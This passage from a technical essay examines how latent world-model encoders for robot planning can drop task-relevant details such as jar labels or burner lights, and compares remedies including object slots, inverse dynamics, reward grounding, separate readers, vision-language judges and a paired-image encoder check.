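| Model | Reach | Pick | Rotate | Place | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 72.2% | 63.3% | 20.0% | 0% | 35.2% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 with the new predictor | 88.9% | 73.3% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 58.3% |
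| Slot-JEPA | 100% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 86.1% |

The researchers even gave the two V-JEPA models an advantage by guiding them with the true target position until the robot's hand was within 30 centimetres. Nearly half of the total gain came from the predictor, and the rest from the slots and the transport cost together. Across three cameras, Slot-JEPA's planning cost correlated with the hand's distance from the goal at 0.79 to 0.89, compared with 0.35 to 0.53 for V-JEPA 2.1.

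These are large gains for planning, but they are little evidence about lost details. The slots approximate V-JEPA 2.1's latents, not the original pixels, so they can't recover a label that V-JEPA 2.1 has dropped. The method also compresses those latents to about 2.5 percent of their original size. Sixteen slots have to cover the whole scene, and using one for an expiry date in a photo of a fridge would barely reduce the total error.

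A slot's description also stays fixed during planning, and only its mask changes. When a burner light turns red, the model can represent the change only if some other slot fits the lit version better. The same problem arises when a die shows a new face but stays in the same place.

Slots look most promising for telling one mug from another, since each mug could have its own mask. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a slot may contain several objects or only part of one. If the flowered mug and the striped mug share a slot, the planner again has no basis for choosing the one in the photo.

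### Inverse dynamics

Recorded actions are another fixed quantity that an encoder can't simplify. Ivashkov and colleagues train with the same inverse-dynamics loss that repaired Strohm and colleagues' disc model, and with no other anti-collapse term. Their network h infers each action from the latents before and after it. If every latent were the same, the best h could do would be to predict the average action, and its error would equal the variance of the actions. h can do better only if the latents record something that the action changed.

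In their simplest test, the agent moved a dot on a white background. The latent had 64 numbers, but nearly all its variation lay in two directions, one for each coordinate of the dot. When the researchers added a second dot that moved at random, the encoder left it out of the latent. Recording the random dot would have made the next latent harder to predict without helping h to identify the action.

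In one test, the model represented the same triangle differently depending on what the agent could do. When the agent could move and rotate the triangle, a decoder trained afterwards could draw it sharply from the latent. When the triangle rotated at random, the decoder drew a blob, the average over all its possible orientations.

The method did well on ordinary planning tasks. It succeeded in 84 percent of trials at moving a cube with a robot arm, compared with 59 percent for LeWorldModel's anti-collapse term. The two performed about equally well on three two-dimensional tasks.

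The latent state keeps less detail about objects that the agent moves only indirectly. In the block-pushing task, a linear probe accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the block's orientation, compared to 93 percent with LeWorldModel's term. A likely reason is that the pusher's own movement usually reveals the action, so h rarely needs information about the block.

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) uses a version of inverse dynamics that might help here. A network predicts every action in a sequence from only the first and last latents. This is meant to preserve unstable modes, in which small differences grow over time, like the tilt of a pole balanced on its end. It should also favor keeping lasting traces of an action. If a robot arm turns on a burner and returns to where it started, the burner light shows what the arm did even though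 its position is the same as before.

Neither version protects details that the agent doesn't influence or respond to, such as Pendharkar's random bit when the actions were random. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that later tasks may need information unrelated to the training actions, but call its loss "a feature rather than a bug". They are right about the random dot, but the loss is a bug in a care robot that has to read a medicine label.

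They also warn that an encoder may pick up distractors that happen to correlate with the recorded actions. The same tendency can be useful, as with recordings of skilled drivers. If a cook throws away old milk, the date on the milk correlates with the cook's actions, which can lead an encoder to keep the date.

Another way to soften the limit is to reserve part of the latent for what the agent doesn't control. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse dynamics to divide the latent into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports that this makes the model more robust than the usual version. The encoder may still fail to record the burner light, but the action loss is no longer the only thing that determines what the latent keeps.

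Inverse dynamics also needs a record of the actions, which most video lacks. A model can infer the actions, but the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that errors in the inferred actions build up in unusual situations, where a world model most needs reliable training data. Leaving a plastic bowl on a hot burner is one of those situations.

### Reward grounding

A reward can depend on any detail, whether or not it is predictable or under the agent's control. Reward grounding adds a network r̂ that predicts the reward from the latent and the action:

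loss = prediction loss + μ × (r − r̂(z, a))²

Pendharkar's game has one random bit and two buttons. Without the bit, the best prediction of the reward is always ½, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Knowing the bit reduces the error to zero, and a small number of reward labels was enough to make the encoder keep it. Bisimulation extends the idea to details that affect only later rewards.

Reward grounding also has an advantage over LeCun's criteria in that it gives more weight to details that affect the reward more. Suppose a robot puts a plastic bowl on a burner in 2 of 20,000 recorded steps, the burner is on in one of them, and the melted bowl brings a reward of −100. Without information from the burner light, the best guess of the reward in those two steps is −50, with a squared error of 2,500 in each. This averages 0.25 over all the steps, the same as in the button game, where the bit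 matters every time.

But somebody has to record the melted bowl. Labels on 5 percent of the steps were enough for Pendharkar because the bit affected the reward in every step. If people labelled a random 5 percent of the robot's steps, they would have a 90 percent chance (0.95²) of missing both bowls. Even a full record would include only one melted bowl, so the network might wrongly link the melting to the bowl's color.

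Training with rewards can also lead the encoder to learn the wrong distinction. If the sugar jar always stood to the left of the salt during training, its position predicts the reward for bringing sugar as well as its label does. The encoder can then leave out the label, and the training results would not show this until someone swapped the jars.

The larger risk is that the next task will be different. Rewards for fetching sugar push an encoder to separate sugar from salt, but not to represent weevils in the flour. A general latent could also lose the weevils, so the added reward term isn't always the cause. The more strictly an encoder keeps only what past rewards depended on, the more likely a new task will require retraining it.

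### Which remedy suits which detail

Reconstruction is the only one of these remedies meant to keep details nobody has thought of. It uses capacity, makes the latent less predictable and, in practice, records small or random details only faintly. It also keeps irrelevant details, such as a television behind the robot arm. Heads and rewards avoid most of these problems because someone specifies which details matter, but they protect only those details. Inverse dynamics keeps details that help infer the recorded actions. Slots mostly change how much weight a planner gives to details that an earlier encoder has kept.

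A designer can combine a decoder, which could give some protection to unforeseen details, with heads that protect the burner light and the labels on medicine. The losses would still compete for the same latent, as the two balls did.

None of the remedies can make a single picture show which of two identical glasses somebody has used. For the other cases, the entries marked "tested" come from experiments on the detail named or a close equivalent. The rest are inferences from how each method works:

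| Remedy | Random bit or landed die | Expiry date in view | Which mug | Burner light | Disc the agent moves | Lung nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with prediction | Yes, but perhaps faintly | Weakly, and less if the decoder has a past frame | Partly, if the mug is large enough | Weakly | Probably | Weakly |
| Random variable z | No, though it helps to plan a throw | No | No | No | No | No |
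| Head for a known quantity | Yes, with labels | Yes, with labels | Yes, with labels | Yes, with labels | Yes (tested on a ball) | Yes, with labels (tested with reports) |
| Object slots | Unlikely | Unlikely | If each mug gets its own slot | Unlikely | Probably | Unlikely |
| Inverse dynamics | Only if actions respond to it (tested) | Only if actions respond to it | Only if actions respond to it | If the robot turns the knob or responds to the light | Yes (tested) | No |
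| Reward grounding | Yes, if it affected past rewards (tested) | If it affected past rewards | If it affected past rewards | If the data include accidents | If it affected past rewards | If the reward depends on a diagnosis |

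## Supplying or checking the detail outside the encoder

Someone who buys a robot with a finished encoder usually can't retrain the encoder, but they can still change what surrounds it, including the form of the goal, the cost function that ranks the plans, and the questions the robot asks. Some of these changes supply a detail that the latent lacks, while others only make better use of what it already contains.

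### Goals in words

A goal photo can't show which of its details matter to the person. The sentence "bring the sugar" makes this much clearer.

After repairing the world model, Strohm and colleagues tested sentences as goals on SLIM, their task with a disc and several small objects. They froze the model and trained a small network to produce a goal latent from the current picture's latents and an encoded sentence. The planner uses this latent instead of one from a goal image. When the disc only had to reach a coloured zone, the planner succeeded in 84 percent of trials with a sentence and 100 percent with a goal image.

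The network might have learned where targets usually lie instead of what the words mean. To check, the researchers swapped the named zone with another, so that a decoy of the wrong colour stood in the usual place. The disc never ended at the decoy in 300 episodes, and it succeeded in 252 of them, compared with 253 without the swap.

Pushing an object into a zone went much worse. On the two middle difficulty levels, a one-sentence instruction gave success rates of 6 and 4 percent, compared with 30 and 17 percent for a goal image. A similar network that received the goal image instead of a sentence did about as well as using the image directly, so the difficulty lies in turning a sentence into a latent. "The red object is at the green zone" describes many possible scenes, but the planner needs a single latent as its target. Splitting the instruction into three stages, starting with "position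 the pusher behind the red object", raised success to 25 percent on both levels. Most of that gain disappeared when the sentences used unfamiliar nouns.

A sentence can specify which detail matters, but it can't restore a detail that is missing from the latent. If sugar on the tray and salt on the tray have the same latent z, then both outcomes get the same score, ‖z − g‖², for any goal latent g computed from a sentence.

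A network that reads the encoder's separate output for each image patch might get around this. Strohm and colleagues' network does so, and it scored 84 percent on reaching a zone, against 53 percent for a version that read only the final latent. If the patch outputs keep a label that the final latent loses, and the latent records where each jar is, such a network could translate "sugar" into "the left jar".

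Other projects besides SLIM use this approach. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) turns an instruction into a series of intermediate goals. It succeeded 84 percent of the time on a task with paths around hazards, compared with 30 percent for an imitation method. *Grounded World Model* (2026) starts from a frozen encoder that already matches videos with language and trains only the predictor.

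A goal can also be specified as numbers. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), a network converted a target position and orientation into a goal latent, and planning succeeded as often as with an observation of the goal. One task specified the cube's final position but not the robot arm's, although the goal latent has to encode some position for the arm. On that task, success fell by up to 10 points if the network didn't also receive the current latent.

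### A separate reader in the planner's cost

If the latent has lost the label, a text reader can supply it. The reader can't read a predicted latent, but a printed label doesn't change, so it can read both jars in the camera picture before the robot moves. Software then stores each result with the position of its jar. Let q be the probability, according to the reader, that a plan picks up the wrong jar. The planner's cost becomes

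cost = ‖ẑ_end − z_g‖² + w × q

where w sets how much the label counts. With w = 1, the three plans from the original jar example score as follows:

| Plan | Latent distance alone | Reader 95% sure, and right | Reader 95% sure, but wrong | Reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sugar, 1 cm off the mark | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| B: salt, exactly on the mark | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| C: sugar, 10 cm short | 1 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 1.50 |

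The planner chooses the sugar when the reader identifies the labels correctly. Nothing in the latent corrects a confident misreading, so if the reader confidently swaps the labels 3 percent of the time, the robot brings salt 3 percent of the time. When the reader is undecided, it adds the same amount to the scores of plans A and B, so a centimetre of placement error again determines which plan the planner chooses. The robot should stop and look closer in that case.

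The choice also depends on the weight w, because plan A beats plan B only if w(1 − 2q) is greater than 0.01. With w = 0.01, even a reader with 95 percent confidence gives only 0.009, which is too little to offset the centimetre.

Looking several times can reduce errors. If each look has an independent 10 percent chance of a misreading, the majority reading from three looks is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. But a torn label or a reflection from a fixed lamp may cause the same mistake every time.

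An instance matcher can fill the same role for a particular mug. Jiang's tests showed that a fixed similarity threshold often rejects the right object, but a planner doesn't need a threshold if all the mugs are in view, because it can just pick the best match.

Details that change during the task need more care. A detector can show that a burner is on, but the cost function also needs a rule that penalises plans that put plastic on it, and the latent has to encode where the plastic bowl will end up. A detector that reads a die helps only after the throw, and the robot then has to plan again.

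Some planners already have a second term in their cost function. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) describes a planner that predicts video for each plan and adds two costs. The first is the pixel distance to the goal image. With that cost alone, the robot often moves straight to the destination without first picking up the object, so a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, supplies the second cost.

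A reader has the same main limit as a training head, which is that somebody has to know that labels matter. But they can add a reader after the first jar of salt arrives by mistake, without retraining anything.

### Judging pictures of predicted outcomes

A vision-language model could provide a more general check. A decoder turns each predicted outcome into a picture or video, and the vision-language model judges whether it shows what the person asked for, so nobody has to list the important details before training.

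In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in simulated kitchens. A control program proposed ten action sequences, a video model generated the result of each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the best. Success improved across a range of tasks and rose with the number of sequences compared.

Judges of this kind can also rank whole control programs. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) generated 4,186 videos of eight programs at work and had GPT-4o score the progress in each video from 0 to 5. The programs' scores correlated at 0.989 with their results on real robots.

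That figure is limited evidence that a planner could rely on the verdicts, because each program's score averages about 500 of them and a planner acts on one at a time. The correlation is also unaffected by any bias that all the programs share. Alzayer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.982 between success in their videos and in the simulator, even though the videos consistently showed more success. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes one cause, which is that a video model may show the robot completing the task after a failed grasp. Further training cut the average error in the model's estimated success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

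These models work from latents that preserve most of the picture. Scardecchia and Yang argue that latents trained without reconstruction discard content that a vision-language judge needs. If a latent has lost whether the jar's label reads "sugar" or "salt", a decoder trained on squared error will draw a blur of both words from that latent, so the judge can at least see that the label is unclear. A decoder trained to draw realistic pictures will pick one of the words at random and draw it clearly.

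If five of ten plans carry the sugar and five the salt, the decoded picture will show "sugar" for about half of each group. The judge passes about five plans, half of which bring salt. A better judge doesn't help, because the decoded word is a guess that contains no information about the real one, even though the picture makes it look like evidence. Scardecchia and Yang's decoder is safer because it can copy the label from a past frame, provided the latent shows which jar moved.

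Sharp pictures don't indicate reliable predictions either. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and 1 for a random one. On a simulated pushing task, the 22 percent of decisions with the best pixel-accuracy scores had an average regret of 0.49, against 0.26 for the rest. The researchers therefore propose a different test of when to trust a prediction, which subtracts a penalty from the predicted advantage of the chosen action. The penalty grows with the model's measured error and with how poorly the training data cover the actions compared. The 22 percent of decisions that passed this test had a regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the others.

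*HaWMPO* (2026) uses a second network to estimate how unreliable each short piece of predicted video is. The network learns from comparisons between predicted and recorded video, which measure similarity in depth, motion, image quality and DINOv3's latents. These comparisons should detect an object that vanishes, but a jar with the wrong word on it could score well on all four measures.

Even with accurate pictures, the judge can fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, tested judges on pairs of simple grid-world episodes, where one succeeded and a small change made the other fail. A good judge should accept the first and reject the second, however the frames are laid out:

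| Judge | Successes accepted, frames in one image | Pairs judged correctly, one image | Pairs judged correctly, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 22% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 rejected nearly everything, while Qwen3-32B accepted every success but never distinguished a success from its paired failure. GPT-4o's verdicts depended heavily on the layout. Newer models may do better, but it would be sensible to test any judge on the same pairs before a robot relies on it.

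Another option is to predict the detail without generating an image of the future. In *Semantic World Models*, Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to predict the answers to questions about future frames, such as whether an object will be on the tray. The model doesn't have to invent an image, but its answers can still be made up.

### More goal images, or a question

A person who finds it hard to describe a goal in words can supply several photos of it that vary every detail that doesn't matter. If the mug is on the shelf in all of them but the die shows a different face in each, the die's face probably isn't part of the goal.

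How the planner combines the photos matters. Suppose the latent has six numbers for the die's face, as before, and one photo shows a six and another a two. Their average is (0, ½, 0, 0, 0, ½), which no real die produces. The squared distance from this average is ½ for a six or a two but 3/2 for a three, so the robot may still turn the die. Using the nearest photo instead has the same problem, because the squared distance is 0 for a six or a two and 2 for a three. If the photos cover all six faces equally, every face has a squared distance of 5/6 from the average, and the die stops affecting the choice.

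Photos taken without a plan can make incidental features seem to matter. Suppose a scene has 20 such features, each equally likely to be in either of two states in each of five photos. The chance that a given feature looks the same in all five is 2 × (½)⁵, or 1/16, so on average 1.25 features will mislead in this way. It is better to move things around deliberately between photos.

A planner can also use earlier tasks to learn which differences usually matter. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) trained a classifier on examples of success and failure from many tasks, so that it could recognise success in a new task from a few positive examples. *Visual Foresight* (2018) applied such a classifier to predicted images and ranked plans by its estimated probability of success. One of its tasks was to put a fork to the right of a plate, which depends on their relative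 position but not on many other details. Such a classifier may still ignore labels on objects if they never mattered in the earlier tasks.

The robot can also ask a person for the missing detail. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) presents a method that chooses questions by how much they narrow down the possible objects and how easily a person can answer them. If there are eight equally likely mugs and four are blue, "Is it blue?" yields 1 bit of information. If only one mug has a chip, "Does it have a chip?" yields 0.54 bits on average, and the owner may not remember.

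Sometimes the robot can find the missing detail by looking again instead. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes an incomplete view from an unclear request, and has the robot gather more visual evidence before it questions the user. If a jar's label faces the wall, the robot can turn the jar to read it. But looking won't show whether the user would accept any mug. If two glasses are identical, the robot may have to ask which one is the user's, since the user may remember drinking from the left one.

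Asking works only if the robot can detect that there is something to ask. If its encoder gives salt and sugar the same latent, the robot treats both jars as the same kind and has no reason to ask which is which.

### The paired-image check

Anyone can test an encoder for this problem before relying on it. They photograph the wanted outcome, change one important detail, photograph it again, and measure the squared distance between the two latents. They then do the same for harmless changes. Made-up results for the jar might look like this:

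| What changes between the two photos | Average squared latent distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.002 |
| The jar moves by 1 cm | 0.01 |
| The label changes from sugar to salt | 0.04 |
| Somebody dims the lamp | 0.30 |

Changing the label produces 20 times as much distance as repeating the photo, so the encoder has recorded the label, and a probe could probably read it. But if squared distance grows with the square of the jar's displacement, the wrong label adds only as much distance as a 2-centimetre placement error, so the planner could still bring the salt.

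The lamp's effect depends on direction. Let a be the change in the latent from sugar to salt, and let b be the mismatch between the light in the goal photo and the light in the kitchen. At the same spot, the sugar costs ‖b‖² and the salt costs

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between a and b. If the two are perpendicular, the lamp adds the same 0.30 to both jars and does no harm. With the numbers in the table, the salt becomes cheaper once cos θ falls below −0.18, which is not far from perpendicular. The check should therefore include pairs in which both the label and the light change.

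The test needs more than one pair, because an encoder may react to the same change differently in different scenes. If the label passes in 30 out of 30 varied scenes, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it would fail in fewer than 10 percent of similar scenes.

If changing the label moves the latent no more than retaking the photo does, the robot needs a separate label reader or a different encoder. If the latent does encode the label, but only weakly, a learned distance may be enough. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) trains an adapter for this purpose on top of a frozen I-JEPA encoder and leaves the world model unchanged.

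Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, carried out a check of this kind on LeWorldModel's block-pushing task. They redrew 4,000 scenes, changing only the block or only the disc that pushes it. Moving the block by one pixel shifted the latent by a distance of 0.82, compared with 0.28 for the disc. The latents of unrelated scenes were typically 19.7 apart. In this task, the latent is therefore more sensitive to the block, which decides success, than to the disc.

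Their results seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, who compared random pairs of frames from the same task and found that latent distance had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the true difference between scenes, compared with 0.70 for DINO-WM. Bhosikar and colleagues reproduced the low figure and attributed it to saturation. Moving the block 16 pixels already produced 59 percent of the distance between unrelated scenes, and moving it 32 pixels produced 88 percent, so larger differences add little to the latent distance. Among the closest 5 percent of pairs, the correlation rose to 0.41. A tester should therefore use pairs that differ by about as much as those the planner will have to judge, rather than random pairs.

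Other researchers have tested changes that don't matter to the goal, as Toso and colleagues did with altered maze backgrounds. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) is a software platform that can vary colour, shape, size and background, which makes it easy to produce pairs of scenes that differ in only one of these. In its tests, even mild changes sharply reduced planning success for most models, and a model's prediction error was a poor guide to its success.

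These tests varied positions, colours and backgrounds. No one seems to have published a paired-image test of a planning encoder on printed labels, lookalike objects or warning lights, though a first test could be done in an afternoon with a camera.

Passing the check shows only that the encoder separates two real photos. But the planner compares the goal with predicted latents, and the predictor may lose a label that the encoder keeps. The tester should therefore also have the model predict the result of a plan for each jar, then have the robot carry out both plans and photograph the results. Each prediction should lie closer to the encoded photo of its own plan's result than to that of the other plan's.
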